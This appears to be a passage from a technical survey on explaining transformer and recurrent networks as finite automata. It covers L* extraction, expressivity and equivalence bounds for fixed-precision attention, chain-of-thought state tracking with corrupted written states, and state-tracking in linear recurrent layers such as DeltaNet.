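Sequence length matters just as much. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a nine-layer transformer on processes with five hidden states, giving it the rules of a new process at the start of each sequence. They measured how far the uncertainty in its predictions was from the ideal observer's. The average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations (the training length), 0.0125 bits over 30 and 0.0288 bits over 50. These errors are all small, but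 the error over 50 observations is nearly 400 times the error at the training length, so reporting only the training-length figure would be misleading.

Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive update that works at any position. The network can't literally be running such an update, since nine layers can't perform 50 updates in a row. A sum of fading contributions, like the one Piotrowski and colleagues found, could also become gradually less accurate without a sudden break at the training length.

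The choice of error measure can also hide failures. Two predictions can be equally uncertain and still give different symbols the highest probability, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions at the training length. An average over random sequences gives little weight to rare ones. In the two-state example, the 11-state automaton errs only on the 1% of runs that reach ten triangles.

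### The five tests

For the networks in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, the four-state account fits the outputs reasonably well at the easy and medium levels. The swaps within a cluster show that treating all its activations as one state has little effect on the next prediction. The state map is also simple, since it only assigns each vector of 64 numbers to the nearest of four centres. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* fixed this map before testing it on fresh sequences. At the easy level, the map identified the hidden state correctly 49.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the ideal observer.

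The transition test is mostly still to do. X measured how often one cluster follows another, regardless of the symbol in between, but nobody has checked how well a cluster and a symbol together predict the next cluster. The clusters seem to leave something out, because the last two clusters together predicted the next one slightly better than the last one alone.

The replacement test is incomplete because X measured how the swaps and forcing changed the output at the same position, but not at later positions. The activations also seem to come from the second and final layer, judging by their label and the usual numbering from zero, and later positions receive no input from that layer. A better test would replace activations after the first layer at position 12 and check whether the predictions at positions 13 and 14 change as the automaton requires. Because the network has only two layers,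 an account in which each cluster causes the next would fail long before the 40th symbol.

The account is economical, with four centres and a table of 16 probabilities. But X chose four because the process has four hidden states, and a network may have a different number. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 networks trained on a task in which the ideal belief takes five values. After attention, the networks' version took only three values, one for evidence in each direction and one for evidence that cancels out. A three-state description would fit that stage of those networks better than a five-state one, even though it describes the ideal observer less well.

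For Mess3, the corresponding choice is between a continuous belief and a very large automaton. With at most ten symbols of context, a prefix tree with 88,573 states would match the ideal observer exactly, but the sum of fading corrections is a far shorter explanation.

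## Automata read off a network's outputs

The four clusters in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* came from a network's activations. We can instead ignore the activations and look for an automaton that gives the same outputs as the network. Such an explanation aims to pass only the first of the five tests, but there is a classical algorithm for finding the automaton, and theorists have proved that an exact one exists for some transformers.

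### The L* algorithm on a small language

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, the algorithm that Weiss and colleagues later used on recurrent networks. In L*, a learner tries to identify an unknown language (a set of strings) by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

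The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a possible beginning of a string, each column is a possible ending, and each entry is the answer for the string they form together. If two beginnings have different rows, their answers differ for at least one ending, so they must lead to different states.

Suppose the language is all strings of 0s and 1s that contain at least two 1s:

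1. The learner starts with the empty string as its only ending and asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. All the answers are "no", so it proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
2. The teacher gives the counterexample 11.
3. The learner adds 1 and 11 as beginnings, along with the strings that are one symbol longer. The empty string and 1 have the same row so far, but adding a 1 to each gives "no" in one case and "yes" in the other. The learner therefore adds 1 as a second ending, which separates them.
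4. The table now looks like this:

| Beginning | followed by nothing | followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |
| 0 | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes |

5. There are three different rows, so the learner proposes three states. The longer beginnings supply the transitions. For example, 10 has the same row as 1, so reading a 0 in the second state changes nothing. The teacher confirms the automaton.

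This took 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. If a finite automaton for the language exists and the teacher always answers correctly, L* returns the smallest one.

### A network as the teacher

We can easily answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder. We can test every string only up to some length, because the number of strings grows exponentially with length.

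Sampling takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. If a network and an automaton agree on 1,000 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of strings from the same distribution. This bound does not apply to longer strings or other distributions.

If two automata with n and m states differ, they differ on some string of at most n + m − 2 symbols, so testing every string up to that length shows whether they are equivalent. To use this test on a transformer, we would need to know that it behaves like an automaton and have an upper bound on that automaton's number of states.

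*Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts a method by Weiss and colleagues that uses the network's activations to search for counterexamples to the automaton learned by L*. The method divides the activation space into cells, which serve as the states of a second automaton, and takes each transition from a single example. It stops when the two automata agree, although the network may still differ from both on some string.

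### What the method extracted

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, with three networks for each task. In the main experiment, the networks had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. The extracted automata were Moore machines, in which each state has an output. The table shows how well they matched the networks on random strings, using an F1 score, for which 1 is a perfect match:

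| Task | Correct number of states | States extracted | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 0 occurred? | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First symbol | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Grid with two places | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Grid with three places | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Brackets, one level | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Brackets, two levels | 4 | 4, two timeouts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
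| Length modulo 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| Length modulo 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| Parity | 2 | 2, one timeout | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

The method had 30 seconds for each network, and every run that finished in time returned exactly the automaton the network was supposed to learn. For the two length tasks, this means the extraction failed, because the networks had learned the pattern only for strings about as long as those in training, while the automata continue it forever. The method's equivalence check didn't find any of the longer strings on which a network and its automaton disagree.

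The high scores on the bracket tasks can also be misleading. A random string of brackets almost always contains an error early on, after which the correct state never changes. On strings of 100 symbols, a model that always gives the most common state as its answer scores about 0.96 or 0.97.

Extraction was most useful when the networks had learned something unintended. In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid strings, to predict which symbols could come next. On the one-level bracket task, where the valid strings are 01, 0101 and so on, the networks correctly judged every random string of 100 symbols valid or invalid. But the extracted automaton had two states instead of three. It had no state for "an error has occurred" and ignored invalid symbols, just as the walker in the grid automaton ignores moves into a wall. The training strings contained no errors,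 so the networks had not been taught to remember one.

The first task in the table shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The network must report whether any 0 has occurred, and the extracted two-state automaton matched it on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But on a string with one 0 followed only by 1s, the network's answer becomes wrong at position 54. Its single attention layer averages over the whole string, so the 0 counts for less with each additional 1. A random string begins with a 0 and 53 1s about once in 18 quadrillion, so random testing would almost never reveal the error.

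Adriaensen and Maene suggest that one-layer transformers generalise well when a few symbols determine the state. In the three-place grid, for example, two moves in the same direction always take the walker to a wall. The network for this task had one head for the current symbol and one for each of the two before it. It failed on long strings of the form 010101…, where the recent moves don't determine the walker's position.

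### Transformers that have an exact automaton

Some transformers behave exactly like finite automata at every input length. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied softmax transformers that store numbers in a constant number of bits, have no position information, and let each position attend only to earlier ones. They proved that these networks recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered automata, also called r-trivial automata, which never return to a state after leaving it.

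The reason is that sums at fixed precision can overflow. In the simplest case, the only non-negative numbers are 0, 1 and ∞, and 1 + 1 is ∞. If a head adds 1 for every symbol 1, its total is 0 if there have been none, 1 if there has been one, and ∞ if there have been at least two. These are the three states that L* found above.

With more bits the head can count further, but always up to some limit. Everything the network can compute about the past therefore reduces to facts such as "at least five earlier positions had this property". Such facts stay true as the string gets longer, so the set of true facts can only grow, and the network can never return to a state it has left.

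To prove the converse, Li and Cotterell had to build a network for every partially ordered automaton. The difficulty is that softmax weights sum to one, so if attention spreads over too many positions, every weight rounds to zero and the head sees nothing. Their solution uses a second layer. Here it is in the extreme case where a head can cover only one position, for the question "has there been an earlier 1?":

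| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer's answer | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mark: a 1 where the first layer's answer is yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second layer: an earlier mark? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Yes in either layer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first layer is wrong at positions 4 and 5 because two 1s come earlier. But only a limited number of positions can receive a mark, so the second layer can safely attend to all of them.

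These networks cannot simulate parity or permutation automata, because those automata keep returning to earlier states. They cannot even check whether the last symbol was a 1. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best network for each of five partially ordered languages reached 100% accuracy. The best accuracy was 52.1% for parity and 64.8% for a language that depends on the last symbol.

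These results match the theory, but rounding can't fully explain them. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position, so training must have failed to find solutions that the arithmetic still allowed at those lengths.

### Other kinds of attention and arithmetic

Small changes to the network enlarge the class of languages it can recognise. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) adds heads that attend only to a fixed number of recent positions. A head that attends only to the previous position makes it easy to check the last symbol. Networks with these added heads still can't recognise brackets nested up to two levels deep.

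The order of additions also matters, because rounding happens after each one. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses networks that add floating-point numbers from left to right. This order lets the networks recognise some aperiodic languages, according to StateBench's hierarchy. The bfloat16 format, for example, can represent every whole number up to 256, but 257 rounds to 256. If a head adds 1 for each R and −1 for each L, its total therefore stops at 256 and −256 but can still move back from either limit, as on a bounded grid with 513 places.

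Attention divides this total by the sum of the weights. If each weight is 1, that sum grows to 256 and stays there. Before the 256th symbol, the head's output doesn't determine the walker's place, since R and RR lead to different places but both give an output of 1 (1/1 and 2/2). From then on, the output is the place divided by 256, so it determines the place however long the string is. The running total passes through the automaton's states one at a time inside a single layer, although each position restarts the sum from the first symbol. Real systems usually add in blocks and at higher precision, so they would round differently.

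Parity remains impossible even with this arithmetic. Once the sum of the weights has stopped changing, a head's only memory is its running total. To track parity, every 1 would have to swap two totals, but adding the same number to both and rounding the results can only make them equal or keep them in the same order.

With log precision, there may be no finite automaton that matches the network exactly. Majority, which checks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, needs precision that grows with the string. If five 0s are added to a string of five 1s and to a string of six 1s, only the second result has more 1s than 0s, so an automaton needs a different state for each original string. The same is true of every pair of counts, so an exact automaton would need infinitely many states, and L* would keep receiving counterexamples and adding states forever.

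Position information can have a similar effect. Nowak and colleagues exclude it because it would make a symbol's effect depend on where the symbol occurs, and an encoding with unlimited position information can produce non-regular behaviour by itself. Most language models use some form of position information, so these exact results don't apply to them directly.

### How long two networks have to agree

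In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn made equivalence queries answerable in principle for fixed-precision transformers. Their paper, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved that if two such networks agree on all strings up to a computable length C, they agree on every string. The networks have no position information, and in their arithmetic, adding enough copies of any positive number gives ∞.

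The proof builds an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two networks have given different outputs. This automaton is also partially ordered. Every symbol in the shortest string that reveals a difference must change the automaton's state, because deleting a symbol that didn't would leave a shorter string that still reveals a difference. The string therefore can't be longer than the automaton's longest chain of state changes.

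Henry and colleagues give two upper bounds on that chain, and C is the smaller of them. For two networks of the same size, they are:

C₀ = 2rLDp^(d+1) + 1

C₁ = (rL + k)! / ((rL)! k!)

L is the number of layers, D is the width, d is the width of each attention head, k is the number of symbols and p is how many different values a number can take. The constant r is large enough that adding r copies of any positive number gives ∞.

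A network with width 8 and four heads has d = 2. In the simplest arithmetic, numbers can only be −∞, −1, 0, 1 or ∞, so p = 5 and r = 2. A more realistic 8-bit format has 256 values: the multiples of 1/16 from −127/16 to 126/16, and the two infinities. In that format, adding 127 copies of 1/16 overflows, so r = 127.

| Values | Layers | Symbols | C₀ | C₁ | Strings to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
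| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4,001 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 8,001 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 256 | 2 | 2 | 68 billion | 32,640 | a number with 9,826 digits |
| 256 | 2 | 8 | 68 billion | 494 trillion | a number with about 62 billion digits |

The last column counts only strings of length C, because the networks give an output after every symbol, which means each run also covers the string's prefixes. A laptop could check the first two cases, but checking the 8-bit cases is infeasible, even though these networks are tiny. Adding heads that see only the previous position makes checking harder still, because only C₀ is then available, and with two layers C₀ triples to about 205 billion.

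The same argument works for a network and a proposed automaton. We add the lengths of the longest chain of state changes in each, plus one for reaching the state that marks a difference. For the 8-bit network with two symbols and the three-state automaton from the L* example, this gives 32,639 + 2 + 1 = 32,642. The teacher's question therefore has a definite answer, but exhaustive testing still could not find it.

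A version for random strings is more practical. If two networks disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a sufficient length, they disagree on less than 3ε at every greater length. For the 8-bit networks with two symbols and ε = 1%, the sufficient length is about 66,400. An ordinary computer could test 300 random strings up to that length, and if it found no disagreement, we could be 95% confident that the networks disagree on less than 3% of random strings at any greater length.

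The required length is about twice C because each random symbol has at least a one-in-two chance of moving the automaton forward until it reaches a state it can never leave. After 66,400 symbols, the automaton has reached such a state on nearly all random strings. The guarantee therefore provides little information about unusual strings, such as a single 0 followed only by 1s.

Even this version is infeasible at the precision of ordinary training, where Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are extremely large. They present their result as a guide to how the required length grows with the network. They also explain why the result is limited to fixed precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proved that no computable formula gives a sufficient length for C-RASP, the programming language that can express majority.

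### The five tests

The automata that Adriaensen and Maene extracted are small and economical. For most tasks, the networks that generalised also had a simple state map, with a separate direction in the final activations for each state, but on the bracket tasks only the error state had a clear direction. The automata fail the replacement test because the networks have one layer, so no later position reads those activations.

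Accurate outputs don't guarantee a map from the network's activations to the automaton's states either. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict which symbols could come next in three languages. For the two languages with partially ordered automata, a linear classifier could separate the states in the activations. The third language's automaton can return to earlier states. The best network's predictions for that language were 98.3% accurate, but even a nonlinear classifier couldn't read the states perfectly from the activations.

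An exact automaton for a fixed-precision network passes the output test at every length. Nowak and colleagues also specify a state for each attention head, which is the list of running sums the head would have for every query it might receive later. This state and the head's next input determine the next state exactly, so the state passes the transition test. But each position in the network computes only the sum for its own query, not the whole list, and obtaining the full state would require a map that goes back over all the stored keys and values.

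The replacement test only repeats the output test here, because changing the state means replacing everything the head has stored about the string.

The worst problem is the automaton's size. A single head of the 8-bit network above has 65,536 possible queries, each with about 16.8 million possible running sums, so the number of possible states has more than 470,000 digits. Most of these states never occur, and the smallest exact automaton may be far smaller. Nowak and colleagues intend the construction as a tool for proving what networks can compute, and don't suggest listing the states of a trained network.

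Even the smallest exact automaton has to reproduce every mistake the network makes. For the network that stops detecting a 0 once 53 1s have followed it, an automaton that does the task correctly has two states, but one that matches the network exactly needs at least 53 to track how many more 1s will cause the error. This larger automaton would predict the error without showing that diluted attention causes it.

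An exact but enormous automaton mainly explains what a whole class of networks can't do. Nobody could draw it or search its states for a bad one, which was the practical reason for wanting an automaton. Still, exactness can sometimes bring the automaton closer to how the network works. Suppose one of these networks gets parity right on all strings of up to 40 symbols. On a string of forty 1s, its answer changes at every step, and its automaton can never return to an earlier state. The automaton must therefore pass through at least 41 different states, one for each count from 0 to 40. The two-state parity automaton is much simpler, but the 41-state chain also shows that the network has to count and must eventually run out of states.

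## Chain of thought and recurrent layers: a state carried forward

Most of the transformers discussed so far had to compute the state from the string in a single pass. Language models usually answer over many passes, writing one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before its answer, can use that text to carry information from one pass to the next. If it writes the automaton's state after every symbol, each pass has to make only one transition.

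### Three passes with five objects

Take two even permutations of five objects. "Rotate" moves the last object to the front, as before, and "turn" moves the third object to the front and leaves the last two where they are. The model reads the string "rotate, turn, rotate" and a colon, then writes one arrangement per pass:

| Pass | Symbol it needs | Latest arrangement | Arrangement it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
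| 1 | rotate | ABCDE (the start) | EABCD |
| 2 | turn | EABCD | BEACD |
| 3 | rotate | BEACD | DBEAC |

The third pass doesn't need the first two symbols, because BEACD already contains everything that matters about them.

Within one pass, each transition must happen at least one layer above the previous one. When the network writes out a state, the next pass reads it at the first layer, so every layer is available again for further transitions. A 12-layer network that writes 100 states runs 1,200 layers in sequence. Its sequential depth grows with the string, so the TC0 bound, which assumes a fixed number of layers, no longer applies.

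This loop can simulate much more than finite automata. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that low-precision softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine by writing about one token per step. In their construction, depth and width still grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, partly because the network numbers its positions in binary. The loop makes each transition easy to compute, but the network still has to find the right tokens in a text that keeps getting longer.

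### Which networks learn to do this

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, compared nine kinds of network on three groups that each have 60 elements:

- Z60, a counter that wraps round at 60
- A4×Z5, a solvable group that pairs the even permutations of four objects with a counter modulo 5
- A5, the even permutations of five objects, which is not solvable

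Each network had one layer and used vectors of 512 numbers. It trained on a million sequences of each length up to 100 symbols, and an answer counted as correct only if every state in the sequence was right.

The transformer with a chain of thought and the LSTM learned all three groups at every length. The single-pass transformer failed on longer sequences, even for A4×Z5, which is solvable and so not ruled out by the complexity limit. Two looped transformers handled somewhat longer sequences before failing. A transformer with blank "pause" tokens before its answer also failed. Pause tokens give a network more positions, but they don't carry a computed state back to the first layer.

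Zhang and colleagues also trained on sequences whose permutations were all of one type, such as three-cycles, and tested on sequences that mixed the types. The chain-of-thought transformer still had perfect accuracy, but the LSTM did not. The transformer's result is evidence against a shortcut that uses only the input symbols, since its training data contained no such mixtures. However, they suggest that the comparison with the LSTM may not be quite fair, because the transformer's training data included all 60 group elements as written states, while the LSTM's input had no written states.

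### Inside one transition

To see how the network makes a transition, Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on A5 sequences of 2 to 20 symbols. They then used activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or feedforward layer with its output from a prompt with a different next state, and measured how the probabilities of the two states changed.

The first feedforward layer at the current symbol and the last few feedforward layers at the latest written state mattered most. Individual attention heads had much less effect. Some heads bring the symbol directly to the position of the written state, while others read it from the colon, where the network has gathered information about the whole string. In the third pass above, the first layer would encode "rotate", attention would bring it to BEACD, and the late layers would combine the two into DBEAC.

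The late layers contain neurons, the hidden units of the feedforward networks, that respond to particular next states. Of the 3,600 pairs of a symbol and a previous state, exactly 60 lead to each next state. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 pairs on which it contributed most to the output and compared them with the 60 pairs for each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 pairs matched. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer, 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the one before that. The threshold is loose, but a random set of 60 pairs would rarely share more than five with any state. About 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched a state on all 60 pairs.

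They also compared the sets of neurons active on two prompts by dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. When the prompts lead to the same state, this ratio is called compression and should be 1. When the prompts lead to different states, the ratio should be 0, and distinction is 1 minus the ratio. The average score was 0.991 for A5 and above 0.99 for the other groups.

This average is a weak test of compression if it covers all pairs of prompts, as the description suggests. About 59 in 60 pairs would then test distinction, and with perfect distinction, a compression of only 0.46 would be enough for a score of 0.991. Zhang and colleagues' plot of all the pairs is dark nearly everywhere, which suggests that compression is much higher. But any network that writes the correct token has to separate the 60 answers somewhere near its output. Finding these neurons therefore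 locates the next state but doesn't explain how the network multiplies two permutations.

### A wrong state in the text

Written states make the replacement test simple, since an experimenter only has to edit a token. If we change BEACD to ABCDE before the third pass, a network that applies δ to the written state will write EABCD, while one that recomputes the state from the symbols will still write DBEAC.

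Zhang and colleagues put false states into the chain of thought. False states before the latest one made almost no difference, but when the latest state was false, the network gave the true next state only 1.7% of the time. So the network relies on the latest written state rather than recomputing the answer from the symbols.

This doesn't quite show that the next state follows δ. Permutations never send two different states to the same state, so a network that applied δ to a false state would never reach the true next state and would score 0. Guessing among 60 states would score 1.7%, which is the observed figure. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the network wrote the state that δ predicts from the false one, which would be the decisive evidence. I expect it did so most of the time, because the network handles the same pair of state and symbol correctly in other strings.

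Zhang and colleagues then trained a network on text with false latest states, and its accuracy rose from 1.7% to 89.6%. In the example, this network would usually write DBEAC even though the state written just before it is ABCDE. It seems to recover the true state from the previous position. When the network processed EABCD in the second pass, it computed BEACD as its next output, and later positions can still attend to those activations. When they blocked the last layer from attending to that position, a probe's accuracy on the correct next state fell from above 90% to nearly zero. The same block made little difference in a network trained without false states.

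If the repair happens only in the last layer, it should fail when there are two false states in a row, because the correct prediction at the first false state would appear only at the top of the network, where the next position can't read it.

### Missing states

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on text that left out some of the intermediate states at random. Linear probes at the latest written state could then read the next state and the two after that. Zhang and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the later states became readable in higher layers. When they suppressed the next state, the one after it also became unreadable, which suggests that the network computes the later state from the earlier one.

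This looks like several ordinary transitions carried out one after another in successive layers of a single pass. Li and colleagues looked for that sequential method in networks that answered in a single pass, but didn't find it. Twelve layers have room for three transitions in sequence but not for 100, so training on short gaps may favour a method that networks trained on whole strings can't use.

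### Longer strings and Liu's scratchpad

The loop didn't make the network work at every length. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, without position information, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought transformer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An LSTM scored perfectly at all of these lengths. The transformer's transition is the same at step 25 as at step 5, so the difficulty may be finding the right symbol. This format puts all the symbols before the states, so at step 25 the network has to find the 25th symbol in a list longer than any it trained on.

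Liu and colleagues avoided that search by alternating symbols and states. For parity, the string 101 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where every second number is a state. With this working text, called a scratchpad, each pass needs only the last two tokens. They also biased attention towards nearby positions. After training on strings of 40 symbols, the network was perfect at every length tested, up to 128, where single-pass transformers had failed. It was also perfect on strings with unusually many or few 1s.

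Without the recency bias, the scratchpad didn't improve accuracy on longer strings, and Liu and colleagues point out that the network can ignore the written states and use the same shortcut as before. The loop is also slower, because the network needs one pass per symbol instead of one for the whole string.

Another way to keep the search short is to discard text. Brösamle and Eckstein study models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. Small models trained this way reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size that kept the whole text failed beyond a certain length. For an automaton, the summary would need only the current state and the unread symbols.

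### Recurrent layers with diagonal matrices

A recurrent network carries its state forward without writing anything. The LSTM does this well but has to process its training strings one symbol at a time. Many newer recurrent layers are linear in the hidden vector, which allows parallel training:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

The matrix A_t can depend on the current symbol. Merrill and colleagues prove that two common designs of this recurrence, S4 and Mamba, cannot run every automaton. In S4, A_t is the same at every step. In Mamba, A_t depends on the symbol but is diagonal, so each number in h is multiplied by its own factor.

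After three steps, the contribution of the starting vector is A₃A₂A₁h₀. If the matrices are diagonal, each number in h is multiplied separately. If A is the same at every step, the product of the matrices is a power of A. Threshold circuits can compute either kind of product in constant depth, even for n steps, and can also add up the contributions of all the symbols. A fixed stack of such layers is therefore in TC0, like a transformer, and can't track permutations of five objects for inputs of every length unless TC0 = NC1.

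Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, so one such layer can't keep track of order through its transitions. But according to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, a stack of layers with complex diagonal entries can track every solvable automaton, using more layers for more complicated ones. This stacking is much like the Krohn–Rhodes cascade in a transformer.

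### Richer matrices

If A_t can be any matrix that depends on the symbol, the layer can multiply permutation matrices and so solve the word problem directly. Merrill and colleagues found that one such layer learned to compose permutations. But full matrices require a lot of computation, since multiplying two of them takes about N³ operations for N states.

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices* reduces this to about N by using A = PD, where D is diagonal and P has a single 1 in each column. The 1 in column q is in the row of the state that follows q, so P is one symbol's state-to-state map written as a matrix. For a one-bit memory cell, the matrix for "set to 0" has both 1s in the top row. The product of two such matrices has the same form because composing two maps gives another map. One layer with N numbers in its hidden vector can represent any N-state automaton.

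The layer still allows parallel training because a computer can multiply the matrices with an associative scan. The scan takes more rounds for longer strings, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The following accuracies are for networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 256. They are the best of three runs:

| Group | Different symbols | Complex diagonal, two layers | Gated DeltaProduct, one layer | Sparse matrices, one layer |
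|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 2 | 15.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
| A5 | 12 | not tested | 60.5% | 100% |
| S5 | 8 | not tested | 57.4% | 100% |
| S5 | 32 | not tested | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Gated DeltaProduct builds each transition from several simple matrices. In the last row, both networks score close to the 0.8% expected from guessing. One sparse layer can represent this automaton exactly, but training didn't produce the weights to do so.

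The researchers also replaced the last layer of a frozen language model with one sparse layer. It learned to track A5 from ordinary English sentences about walking or taking a bus, which stood for the permutations. Diagonal layers failed even on the lengths used in training.

### One head that swaps

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses the transition matrix

A = I − βkkᵀ

where k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the current token. The matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves everything else alone. With β = 2, that part changes sign. Suppose the state is a list of two numbers and k is (1, −1)/√2. Then (3, 5) becomes (5, 3), so the layer has swapped the two numbers. If β can't exceed 1, the part along k can shrink or vanish but never change sign, and a swap is impossible.

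*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* looked for such swaps in a trained network. The task was to follow permutations of five variables in short Python sessions that sometimes printed a value. A DeltaNet with 280 million parameters learned this in all five runs when β could go up to 2, and it still worked on longer sessions. Neither the same DeltaNet with β limited to 1 nor a transformer of the same size learned to track the variables.

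One head, the third in layer 12, kept β near 2 for most tokens. Its k vectors also spanned far fewer dimensions than any other head's, as one would expect if it handled only the order of five variables. When the researchers reduced the range of β for each head in that layer separately, accuracy fell only for the third head.

This is strong evidence that the state passes through that head, but disabling a head isn't the same as replacing its state. A direct test would replace the head's hidden matrix with the one from a session with a different arrangement and check whether later printed values change as δ predicts.

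The head would also have difficulty if the program made swaps at random. An observer would then have to track the probability of each arrangement, and a linear layer can't do the rescaling step when those probabilities are updated. In one example from the paper, each random swap followed by a printed value halves a number the network needs, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, until it rounds to zero.

### The five tests

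For the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on A5 without false or missing states, the 60-state automaton gives the right outputs up to about 21 symbols. The state map needs no fitting, because the state is a token in the text. A table from 60 tokens to 60 states takes about 350 bits, compared with roughly 490,000 for the linear map in the earlier estimate. The objections to flexible maps don't apply, because a map this simple can't be doing the computation itself.

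The evidence on transitions is good but indirect. Only a false latest state affects the answer, and false earlier states don't, as we would expect if each state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. The replacement test still needs a count of how many answers agree with δ. With that count, it would be a cleaner test than most activation patching, since it changes one token and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.

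### The network or the network with its text?

A single pass of this network has no loop. It takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state, so it implements δ. The automaton describes a larger system that includes the network, the text and the program that adds each new token to the text. If we deleted all the activations after every pass and kept only the text, the system would continue exactly as before. A network that runs a scan is different because it doesn't use its finished states to compute the next answer.

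A network with a recurrent layer can contain the whole automaton, because the layer carries the state in a hidden vector or matrix instead of in text, and the loop is part of the architecture.

The larger system is an automaton only if the network relies on the states it writes. A scratchpad without a recency bias can contain correct states that the network does not use. A network trained with missing states passes through some states that never appear in the text. The network trained on false states mostly uses its earlier activations to correct the text, so editing a step to change the answer would usually leave the answer unchanged.

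Zhang and colleagues describe that last network as having a robust automaton. It is robust in that it usually gives the right state, but the same behaviour makes it fail the replacement test for an automaton whose state is the latest written token. An automaton whose state is partly in the activations might still fit. The networks trained with and without false states write the same text on an uncorrupted string, so we have to change a written state to tell them apart.
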